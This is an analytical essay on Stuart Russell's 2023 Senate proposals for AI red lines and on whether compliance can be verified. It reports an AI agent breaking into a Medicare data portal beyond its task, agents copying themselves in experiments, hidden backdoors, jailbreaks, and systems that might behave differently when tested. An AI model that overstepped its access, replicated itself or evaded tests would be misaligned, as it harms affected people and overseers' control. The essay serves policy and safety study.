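# Stuart Russell's 2023 Senate testimony on AI red lines and the objection that safety cannot be proved

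## What Russell asked the Senate to do in July 2023

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook of the field. On 25 July 2023 he testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate and asked Congress to specify behaviours forbidden to any AI system on the market, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or helping people build biological weapons. A system that did any of these would have to leave the market. Such behaviours are now usually called "red lines". Russell also wanted developers to have to show that a system is safe, instead of regulators having to show that it is dangerous. Critics answer that nobody can show that present AI systems are safe, so the rule would either have no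 effect or amount to a ban.

### The hearing and the companies' promises

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut presided, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the ranking (senior minority-party) member. The other two witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. Blumenthal wanted the hearing to lead to "real laws, enforceable laws", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

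Four days earlier, the White House had announced weaker, voluntary commitments on AI safety from seven companies. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the privacy group EPIC, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises. In the first, the companies promise to "red-team" their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find out what harm they can do. They promise to give "significant attention" to weapons risks, hacking and models' capacity to copy themselves.

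Where the promises mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than any then on release, so they did not apply to GPT-4 or its contemporaries. The companies intended to keep the promises only until regulation covered the same issues. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, points out that the text does not explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". Russell made a narrower complaint, that the companies had listed several kinds of unacceptable behaviour but promised only to pay attention to them.

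### Why nobody could vouch for the systems

Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Russell explained them in his written testimony, which his centre published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). A language model estimates how likely a sequence of words is. For example, "happy birthday" is common and "happy under" is rare. The model can therefore predict the next word in a text. A model that uses only the previous three words produces roughly grammatical sentences that drift off the subject. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described used about 3,000 preceding words and could write coherent text, including long arguments and working computer programs.

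A large language model is a circuit with a vast number of adjustable numbers, called parameters (175 billion in Russell's example). Training makes small adjustments to them to improve the model's predictions on several hundred billion words of text, and nobody writes the rules it follows. Two further rounds of training then turn the predictor into a usable assistant. In one, the model learns from conversations that paid workers have written; in the other, it learns from people's rankings of its possible answers. Russell noted that the ranking stage reduces the frequency of dangerous answers, such as help with bioweapons, "although not to zero".

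Russell called LLMs black boxes, opaque in the sense that engineers can read every parameter but cannot say what the parameters jointly do. In his account, the designers of earlier AI assembled it from parts they understood and could usually predict what a change would do. He also raised a more speculative worry about goals. People write to persuade, to sell or to win affection, so a machine that imitates their writing may pick up such goals, and nobody has a way to find out which. His main illustration was a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept urging a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. A single conversation is thin evidence about goals, but the claim of opacity does not depend on it.

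Opacity leaves developers relying on tests. A test runs the system on chosen inputs and records what happens. It can reveal a fault, but it cannot guarantee how the system will behave on inputs that nobody tried. A proof uses mathematical reasoning to establish that a statement holds for every input it covers, as long as its assumptions are true. The difference is especially large for an LLM, because tests can cover only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000 to the power of 3,000 different texts of 3,000 words, a number with about 14,000 digits.

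Russell gave an example from his own group's research. Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player had, in effect, passed a very long test, yet an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would not have troubled a human opponent. He also cited work showing that whoever trains a neural network for a client can plant an undetectable backdoor in it, so that a suitably crafted input produces any output the attacker wants. Asked about countermeasures at the hearing, he said he leaned towards methods offering "mathematical guarantees rather than just best-effort guarantees", and that the understanding needed for them was still in its infancy.

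### Four proposals in five minutes

Russell's opening statement contained four proposals, which he offered under the slogan "move fast and fix things".

Russell's first proposal was an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine. His second was a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill human beings, "particularly when attached to nuclear weapons". In his written testimony, he extended this ban to civilian uses, such as a door camera that can shoot intruders, and suggested that the simplest rule would be that no computer may control a device designed to inflict physical harm.

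His third proposal was a kill switch that someone must activate if a system breaks into other computers or replicates itself. In writing, Russell called this a termination obligation and took it from 2018 guidelines from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. The stricter written version requires the provider to build in a "demonstrably effective" way to stop the system and any copies or active programs it has created, and to use it when set conditions, such as self-replication, are detected. Russell's testimony does not address the problem that self-replication, which triggers the switch, is also the event most likely to put copies on machines the provider does not control.

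The last proposal was compulsory removal from the market, or involuntary recall, for systems that break the rules. Russell's examples of violations ranged from defaming real individuals to helping terrorists build biological weapons. Later in the hearing he added that the recall would last until the company could demonstrate that the system "will never do that again". He thought this would push companies to understand their own products. Blumenthal liked the idea, but as a state attorney general he had seen recalls fail because many consumers did nothing about them. He wanted "a cop on the AI beat" to enforce them. Russell agreed that a duty to report incidents would have to come first.

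The right to know and the ban on killing restrict how people may use AI, so a company can choose to comply with both. But choosing is not enough to ensure that its model will never help a terrorist, so the objection about proof applies mainly to the kill switch and the recall.

### What the written testimony adds

The spoken proposals rest on a general rule that appears only in the written text. Russell argued that in nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals, the provider must show that a product meets stated safety criteria before anyone may sell or deploy it. "If that's not possible," he wrote, "so be it." He added sandwiches to the list, citing food safety experts' assurance that far more regulations apply to sandwiches than to AI systems.

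He also wanted the government to license providers and to register hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He did not think this need be onerous. A US restaurant needs about ten permits to open, and about 50,000 new restaurants still open each year. A new federal agency would write the detailed rules, since the technology changes too fast for Congress to keep up by passing bills. He cited the European Union, which had to add a new section to its draft AI Act because no one had been thinking about LLMs when the drafting began. An agency would also bring expertise into government and make it easier for the United States to take part in international coordination.

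Russell's list of unacceptable behaviours starts with self-replication and "cyberinfiltration" (breaking into other computer systems), followed by defamation. Elsewhere in the testimony, he also calls systems that give guidance on biological and chemical weapons unacceptable. Another rule "might" forbid systems from revealing secret or proprietary information from their training data.

The testimony is less clear about when these rules take effect. Russell said in one passage that all AI systems must satisfy the basic requirements to be deployed, and in the next that a system which exhibits unacceptable behaviour should be withdrawn. Withdrawal needs only a documented violation, whereas permission to deploy needs some evidence that no violation will happen. Russell did not say whether a long series of clean tests might be enough or only a mathematical proof. The charge that he was asking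 for the impossible is much stronger if he meant a proof.

### Two common misreadings

Russell used the phrase "red lines" in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum on AI on 6 December 2023, which calls for systems "crossing these 'red lines'" to be terminated and removed from the market. The phrase appears in neither the written text of his July testimony nor his remarks at the hearing, though many people remember that testimony as a call for red lines. The behaviours are nearly the same in the July and December statements, so using the later label for the July proposals does little harm.

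Russell did not tell the Senate in July to demand a proof of overall safety straight away, and thinking he did is a more serious mistake. The December statement may again be partly responsible, because it is blunter. In it Russell asked for "proofs that systems will not exhibit certain obviously unacceptable behaviors". These proofs would cover particular behaviours, and he called "safe" too general and ill-defined to serve as a requirement.

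In his July testimony, Russell conceded that the basic requirements were "necessary but not sufficient conditions for safety", so a system could meet all of them and still do harm. He admitted that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, or how to identify the earlier systems whose further development might lead to them. Regulators could not prescribe an approved design, as they do for standard nuclear plants, because no AI design offered reasonably assured safety. He said provably safe AI would come "eventually" and the law could require it then. In the meantime, he relied on regulation and "a pervasive culture of safety". He also conceded that policing the spread of software is essentially impossible, and suggested that computer hardware might one day run only programs that come with a proof of their own safety.

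These concessions answer the cruder version of the objection, but I don't think they answer it fully. A company whose model has once given weapons advice must still show that the model will never do so again, and testing alone cannot establish this because it would have to cover every possible input.

### What Amodei and Bengio wanted

The other witnesses shared Russell's alarm and much of his programme, but they put the weight elsewhere.

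Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, was most concerned with biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the specialised knowledge that most people lack for making biological weapons. Models at the time could fill in some of the missing steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers put safeguards in place. He asked Congress to secure the supply chain for chips and models and to require new models to pass a battery of safety tests before release.

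Amodei's third request, for money to develop the science of testing AI, bears most directly on Russell's scheme. He said this science was in its infancy and that regulation would be "a rubber stamp" unless it was funded through the standards institute NIST and a proposed national research resource. He expected regulators to pass at least one system as safe and later find out that it was not, so he also supported a recall mechanism. Amodei, who heads an AI company, acknowledged in writing that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

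Bengio's position on the burden of proof was closer to Russell's. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) called for licences for people and companies with access to highly capable systems, independent audits, and a ban on powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe". He also wrote that no current advanced system was demonstrably safe against loss of control. Together, these statements could rule out many frontier systems, depending on what counts as powerful and convincingly safe.

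Russell also wanted a large increase in safety research, and work on countermeasures against "rogue" AI in secure laboratories under multilateral oversight. He told the senators that regulation and liability might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but he did not explain the calculation. The countermeasures were meant for the remaining risk, especially from people who ignore the rules.

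### "This is no excuse"

Russell anticipated the main objection, telling the subcommittee that developers might say they find such behaviour too hard to prevent because an LLM cannot tell true from false and only tries to be helpful. "This is no excuse" was his one-sentence reply.

The excuse he imagined suits some of his examples better than others. A model with no notion of truth may defame somebody by accident, and one designed to help everyone may help a terrorist, but neither point explains why a system would copy itself to another machine. Russell did not dispute that prevention is hard, and his written testimony had called existing safety methods "highly porous". He argued that developers should bear the consequences of that difficulty. A manufacturer may not sell an aircraft it cannot show to be airworthy, however difficult the engineering, and Russell saw no reason to treat the maker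 of a chatbot differently.

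## Whether red lines can be defined and their crossing detected

Russell's case for red lines starts from the admission that nobody can write down everything "safe" means for a general-purpose machine. He told the Senate that nobody could say which kinds of AI system are guaranteed to be safe. But people can agree on some things a system must never do, and a regulator can check for those without a full definition of safety. The plan depends on stating the forbidden act precisely and detecting it when it happens.

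### From the testimony to an international campaign

Chinese and Western scientists took up the idea on 10 and 11 March 2024 in Beijing, at the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the resulting statement, including Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* also lists Russell as a signatory. The signatories agreed on five red lines: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks, and deception.

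The replication line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* rules out any system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The signatories also counted creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability as replication. Their line on power seeking forbids actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence, which leaves a regulator to decide how much is undue. In its later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, IDAIS, like Russell, put the burden of proof on developers, who must demonstrate to national authorities that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross lines like those in the earlier Beijing statement.

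The largest campaign came on 22 September 2025, when the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly. In their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the organisers ask governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026. By the organisers' count, more than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. According to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, the text only suggests possible lines, such as bans on bioweapon design, mass surveillance and AI impersonation, so signatories did not have to agree on them. That probably made signatures easier to collect, but it leaves the lines undefined.

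### Uses, behaviours and nine examples

Russell and eight colleagues had worked on that problem six months earlier in *AI red lines*, a March 2025 article for the World Economic Forum. They distinguish unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours. Limits on use, such as a ban on certain kinds of video surveillance, restrict what people may do with AI, while limits on behaviour restrict what the system itself may do, regardless of who asks or why. In their example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) must not spy on people through webcams, even if this would help it fulfil a legitimate request. Governments usually enforce limits on use by punishing offenders afterwards. For behaviours, Russell and his colleagues also want requirements on a system's design before anyone deploys it.

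They look for three properties in a good red line. Clarity means the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means crossing the line does severe harm and clearly violates social norms. Universality means the line holds across contexts, countries and times. They add that compliance should be hard enough to force better engineering, so a simple output filter should not suffice. This requirement is in tension with clarity, because a ban on a list of phrases would be perfectly clear and a filter could satisfy it.

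The article gives nine examples of red lines. AI systems must not copy themselves, break into computer systems, advise on weapons of mass destruction, physically attack people, impersonate humans, defame real people, carry out unauthorised surveillance, spread private information or discriminate. The writers stress that they are not recommending all nine as law, and they concede that three are not clear enough. Whether advice on weapons is effective depends on what the user intends and already knows. Defamation has borderline cases and differs between legal systems, and countries disagree about which groups discrimination law should protect.

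This concession weakens the 2023 proposals more than the article suggests, because Russell's list for the Senate included both weapons advice and defamation. Weapons advice is also perhaps the example with the highest stakes. The Beijing signatories instead proposed that no system should "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. In principle, researchers can measure an increase by comparing people who use the system with people who don't. Someone must still decide how large an increase counts as substantial, and the measured increase will differ between novices and trained biologists.

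Copying and breaking in look much easier to define. Of the two, copying turns out to be the harder.

### When a copy counts as self-replication

Russell and his co-writers word the red line on self-replication in two ways in the same article. Their introduction mentions "unauthorized self-replication", while their list says that AI systems must not "autonomously create copies of themselves". Three cases show how much these wordings differ.

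Suppose an agent backs up a company's disks, one of which holds the agent's own parameters. Read literally, the list of red lines forbids this, because the agent has copied itself without a person operating it. Yet the company asked for the backup, and the copied file does nothing until a computer runs it. A rule that covered only running copies would allow the backup, but it would also allow the agent to leave the same file on a stranger's computer, until someone or something ran it.

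In another case, an agent with a large task starts a second instance of the same model on the company's own servers and gives it part of the work. The agent has chosen to create a working copy of the model, so a ban on all autonomous copying would forbid this, although the design is common in agent products and mostly harmless. If the rule covers only unauthorised copies, the company can avoid a violation by authorising the design.

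Finally, an agent places a working copy of itself on an outside machine without the owner's knowledge. Every version of the rule forbids this, and this is the case people worry about, because the developer may be unable to shut the copy down.

The word "unauthorised" therefore sorts the cases well, but it changes what an inspector must look for. Under a ban on all copies, the inspector has to establish only what the system did, whereas a ban on unauthorised copies also requires a record of who allowed what, and the law has to name who can give permission. If any user can, a criminal who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) authorises every copy by asking for it. The line would then restrict the user instead of the system, losing the distinction that the 2025 article was meant to draw. A stricter rule might require consent from the owner of the receiving computer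 and from the provider, who would have to keep each copy within reach of the shutdown mechanism that Russell proposed in 2023. Providers of open-weight models could hardly comply, since they don't control the copies that people download.

Violations that are easier to define are harder to detect. A company can log every file and running program on its own servers and compare them with what it has permitted. It can also watch for large transfers out of its network. But its logs don't cover a copy of the AI system running on an outside machine, which is the clearest violation and the hardest for the developer to observe.

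### What the replication experiments measured

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that AI systems had already crossed the red line on self-replication. They built agents from two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, told each agent to replicate itself, and did not intervene. The Llama agent produced a live, separate copy of itself in 50% of trials and the Qwen agent in 90%. In a larger study in March 2025, the group found that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. The group also described cases in which a system copied itself without explicit instruction.

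RepliBench, published in April 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses 86 tasks in 20 families to measure four abilities a system would need to spread by itself: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of its own parameters, running a copy on other machines, and keeping it running. Of the five leading models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. In 15 of the 20 families, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that held for 9 families. The models did badly at passing identity checks and at setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so the finding of no credible threat can't be assumed to hold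 for current models.

The two groups' results look contradictory because the groups set different thresholds for success. An agent can produce a running copy in a laboratory and still be unable to pay for a server or persist on one. Whether the first Fudan experiment counts as a violation also depends on how the red line is worded. It violates the Beijing statement, which rules out any system *able* to copy itself without human approval and assistance, because these agents needed no assistance. It would not violate a ban on unauthorised copying, because the researchers had ordered the copies. Whether it would violate a ban on "autonomous" copying depends on whether the word means without help or without being told to.

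RepliBench likewise measures ability, which testers can examine before release, rather than how often a system would copy itself unasked in ordinary use. A regulator enforcing a rule about behaviour would need to know that frequency, which is much harder to measure because unprompted copying may be rare and may depend on circumstances that no tester thought to set up.

### The break-in at the Medicare portal

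The red line against breaking into computers has been tested in practice. In June 2026 an agent run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a fairly exact timeline, based on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at another Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything.

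The agent entered parts of a system that it had no permission to enter. No one had asked it to, and its task was harmless, so the example fits the definition of a behavioural line almost as well as the webcam example does.

Noticing the break-in took much longer. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, having reviewed what the company described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company then waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. It used a public tip-off address, where staff found the message the next afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post on a blog about AI incidents, reports that OpenAI has since said it wanted to finish investigating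 before giving a detailed account, and has accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

Russell's 2023 rules would have done little here. His recall removes a product from the market, but this agent was internal and ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so there was no product to withdraw. Russell did not say whether a violation in the laboratory should count against related models on sale. His kill switch, which covers break-ins in his spoken testimony, must operate when someone detects the violation. By August, OpenAI's staff were reading the records of a past run, so the switch would have had nothing to stop. The IDAIS wording is broader because it applies to systems that companies develop as well as those they deploy.

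A reporting duty would have helped more. Russell's written testimony doesn't propose one, although at the hearing he agreed with Blumenthal that such a duty would have to come before recalls. Neither of them named a deadline. If the law had required a report within three days of discovery, Australia would have been told by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it was. Such a deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery, and a company that fears penalties for late reporting has some reason to look less carefully. Lawmakers could address this with a separate duty to monitor. Russell and his 2025 co-authors ask for continuous monitoring, with automated audits and human oversight.

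The Australian government is now moving in this direction. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the government's review of the incident, which recommended that it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour. Ministers also plan a regulator able to penalise companies that do not notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", although he described its direct effects as minor. Russell's scheme would likewise have to treat a crossing as serious even when it does little damage, or the rule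 would operate only after a disaster.

### Lines that miss superintelligence and lines that catch everything

Some critics think such lines are too narrow. A superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, might take control of events without copying itself or breaking into anything. It could instead use abilities that Russell himself described in his testimony. He said that AI systems can already send email, post on social media, buy goods and services online and hire people for any task. These actions are all legal, and none is among the nine examples, except where a system hides that it is a machine.

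Russell never claimed that his requirements were sufficient. He could best reply that a system escaping human control would probably have to cross one of the lines, for instance to avoid being switched off, and that companies able to rule out such acts would understand their systems much better than they do now. This reply is somewhat convincing for a clumsy system, but less so for one that gains influence because people willingly hand it over. The Beijing line on power seeking addresses that possibility directly, but it relies on the vague word "unduly".

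The opposite approach is to ban the dangerous kind of system itself, as a bill introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would do. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Matching people is a low bar for the word "superintelligence". A further test covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

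The bill would also ban precursors, a class of systems that Russell told the Senate nobody could delineate. It defines a precursor trait as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six of them. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, inside a company or outside it. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another concerns hacking. In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen of the libertarian magazine Reason observes that the bill's sponsors credit today's models with both abilities in their press release. By the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw systems already in use.

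Schlangen is right about the text. The sponsors could answer that they intend this, since the same bill would pause advanced AI development until a regulator has set rules, but the ban on precursors would still apply to any system with a listed trait after the pause ended. The phrase "could lead to" has no obvious lower limit. A program that automatically tunes the settings of a training run speeds up AI research a little, and engineers used such programs long before ChatGPT. Some people who favor regulation also object to the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023 and is open to a temporary pause, yet Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill because it "clearly goes too far". Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI, a process the current bill mentions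 once and does not define.

Much of the difficulty in defining red lines comes from banning a capacity instead of an act. In October 2026 security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs. OpenAI's agent used a similar ability to get into the Medicare portal. A ban on the capacity to hack might have kept that agent from running, but it would also have taken a useful tool away from the people repairing the websites. A ban on unauthorised break-ins would let them keep using it. However, testers can look for a capacity before release, while a regulator cannot enforce a ban on an act until the act has happened and somebody has found it, unless developers must show in advance that it will never happen.

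## Whether compliance can be proved

A developer who must show in advance that a system will never cross a red line can test the system or try to prove that it won't. Such a proof is called formal verification. It shows mathematically, in a form a computer can check, that a system meets a precisely written requirement. Critics say that nobody can produce one for present AI systems. They cite a theorem about the limits of checking programs and three practical problems: neural networks are too large, nobody can write the requirement down, and nobody can describe the world accurately enough.

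### What no checker can decide

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no checking program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No program can always determine whether another program will ever copy itself to another machine. If such a checker existed, we could also use it to find out whether any program P ever finishes. We would write a new program that runs P in isolation and then, if P finishes, copies itself to another machine. The checker would show whether the new program ever copies itself, and therefore whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always determine whether another will finish.

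The theorem applies to an agent that runs a language model in a loop, keeps notes and writes its own programs, at least if its memory can grow without limit. It does not apply to a single step of the model, which reads a text of limited length, does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always finishes. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, adds that a verifier is a program or a person that can be wrong, so somebody has to verify it too. Engineers reduce this risk by keeping proof checkers small, but they cannot remove it.

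A more recent argument concerns single outputs. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes one interaction (the input, the output and the policy) as a string x. The Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan shows that, for large enough n, a given formal system cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n". If it could, a small program could search through all possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, then print x. This program's length grows only with the number of digits in n, so for large n it would be shorter than n, contradicting the statement.

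Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a certain complexity, but this does not follow. The unprovable part is the claim about complexity, which a regulator does not need. For example, if a policy requires every output to begin with a capital letter, a computer can confirm that any given output complies, however complex the rest of it is. Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof to each output, but if the conclusion were correct, some of those proofs could not exist.

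### From 9,000 lines of code to billions of parameters

The standard example of a large verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Gerwin Klein and colleagues published its first full proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years, including the time spent developing tools. In August 2026 the verification company Proofcraft (2026) completed a further proof, for one family of ARM processors, that the kernel stops applications from obtaining information without authorisation.

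Programmers wrote each line of seL4 for a reason, and the proof can follow those reasons. Nobody has a comparable account of a language model's parameters. Tools for verifying neural networks instead calculate limits on how far the output can move when the input varies within a small range. The 2023 edition of an annual competition for such tools included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, and the requirement was only that small changes to a picture should not change its label. The language model in Russell's testimony had 175 billion parameters, over 1,200 times as many, and a red line would have to hold for every possible text, not just for slight variations on one picture.

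Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification. Computers also round the numbers they calculate with, so a proof that assumes exact real numbers may be mathematically valid but wrong about the machine.

### Saying what must not happen

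Verification requires a safety specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. The rule "Do not help build a weapon" has no agreed formal version, because the effect of advice depends on who reads it.

Narrower rules are easier to write. Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* criticises the idea of proving that a DNA sequence is harmless. A reader objected in a comment that the proposals include the much more modest goal of DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. A programmer could specify that rule, but the list would miss a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to include.

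Another comment on Dickson's essay shows why it would be hard to prove that a program will never break into other computers, even though that rule looks simple to specify. A program might exchange a series of ordinary messages with a database server on the internet and happen to trigger an unknown bug in it. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might contact, including flaws that the systems' owners have not found. Proving that a piece of software is secure against attack is much easier, because the engineer can examine the software itself.

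### Describing the world

A proof about the effects of an action also needs a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. Any error in that description carries over into the conclusion.

Dickson illustrates this with the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to check that its onboard software would not fail because of bugs in its design. The check did not cover the landing or the possibility of a faulty transistor in the computer. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

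Biology is much harder to model. Dickson's benchmark is a 2022 simulation of a single, deliberately simple cell, which covered 20 minutes of its life. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its harm. Dickson assumes that predicting whether a virus is harmful requires simulating all of this. That is a very demanding standard, since biologists often recognise a dangerous virus by its resemblance to known ones. But the critics' point is that such an informed judgement is not a proof.

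Even with a perfect model, someone must establish that the machine in use is the one described in the proof. A person using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell which program is answering. Dickson expects proofs about deployed systems to need continuous physical inspection, with access to hardware and source code that AI companies are unlikely to grant.

### Why testing does not fill the gap

Without a proof, a company might offer a very long record of tests with no violations. Suppose a system violates a rule on a fraction p of queries. The chance of no violations in n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n queries with no violations, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n.

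For a service that answers a billion queries a day, or 365 billion a year, a limit of one violation a year means a rate below one in 365 billion. To show that the service meets this limit, a tester needs about 1.1 trillion trials without a violation, equal to three years of its traffic. A single violation during the test would raise the number of trials needed to about 1.7 trillion. Nobody can read that many answers, so another program would have to judge them, and if it missed half of the violations, the required number of trials would double.

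The calculation also assumes that the test queries resemble real ones, but some users will look for queries that the testers missed. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently in it, so more tests of the same kind would add little evidence.

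Russell has often compared AI with nuclear power. He says the required interval between major accidents rose from 10,000 years to a million and then to 10 million. The chatbot service would need 30,000 years of traffic without a failure to show by testing alone that it met the 10,000-year requirement.

Nobody has run a reactor for 10,000 years, so engineers calculate how often one is likely to fail from the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. If two safety systems each fail independently once in a thousand demands, both will fail once in a million. An AI company could try the same calculation with a model and a separate filter on its answers, but a cleverly worded request may get past both, so their failures are not independent.

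The nuclear figures all allow some accidents, but Russell's condition for ending a recall was that the system "will never do that again". Read literally, that condition is stricter than any nuclear standard, and no amount of testing could show that a system meets it.

### Designs built to be checked

Rice's theorem is the easiest objection to answer. It concerns a checker that must give the right answer for every program, whereas a regulator can use one that sometimes returns "not proved" and can reject those programs. Some safe programs will fail the check, and their makers will have to rewrite them. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who favours provable safety, made this reply in the discussion of Dickson's essay, arguing that engineers need not verify software in general if they design their own systems so that verification is possible. The Linux operating system already handles certain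 small add-on programs this way, loading only those its checker can show to be safe.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose authors include Russell and Bengio, proposes a general scheme that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification within the model. This evidence may be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Dickson interprets the advocates as promising failure rates of zero, which fairly describes some of their claims but not this scheme. Probabilistic limits would also bring Russell's demand closer to the nuclear standards.

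The scheme suits an AI system that controls a power grid. Engineers have equations for the grid, and they can specify that voltages stay within set limits. The proof might use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases as the system settles, just as a ball's height decreases when it rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Finding such a function is difficult, but checking it is comparatively easy. Engineers have no comparable starting point for a chatbot that might give weapons advice, because its surroundings consist mainly of people.

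Developers can also leave the network unverified and check its output. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that even an AI whose workings nobody understands should supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, so that a small trusted program can check the proof before the action is taken. Developers can instead prove that the software around the network limits what the network can do, though this works much better for some red lines than for others.

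With a kernel like seL4, a developer could prove that an agent cannot access the file holding its own parameters, whatever the network outputs. This would block the most direct route to self-replication, provided the hardware works as assumed. It would not stop an agent built on an open-weight model from downloading a second copy from a public website. Cutting the agent off from the internet would prevent that and most break-ins, but also much of the work people want agents to do. Isolation gives no protection against weapons advice, since the harmful output is text that the user reads.

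### What AI-written proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to do much of the work of verification. An AI can search for proofs too complicated for people to find, and a simple program can check them. People need not trust the AI that found a proof, because however intelligent it becomes, "it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood".

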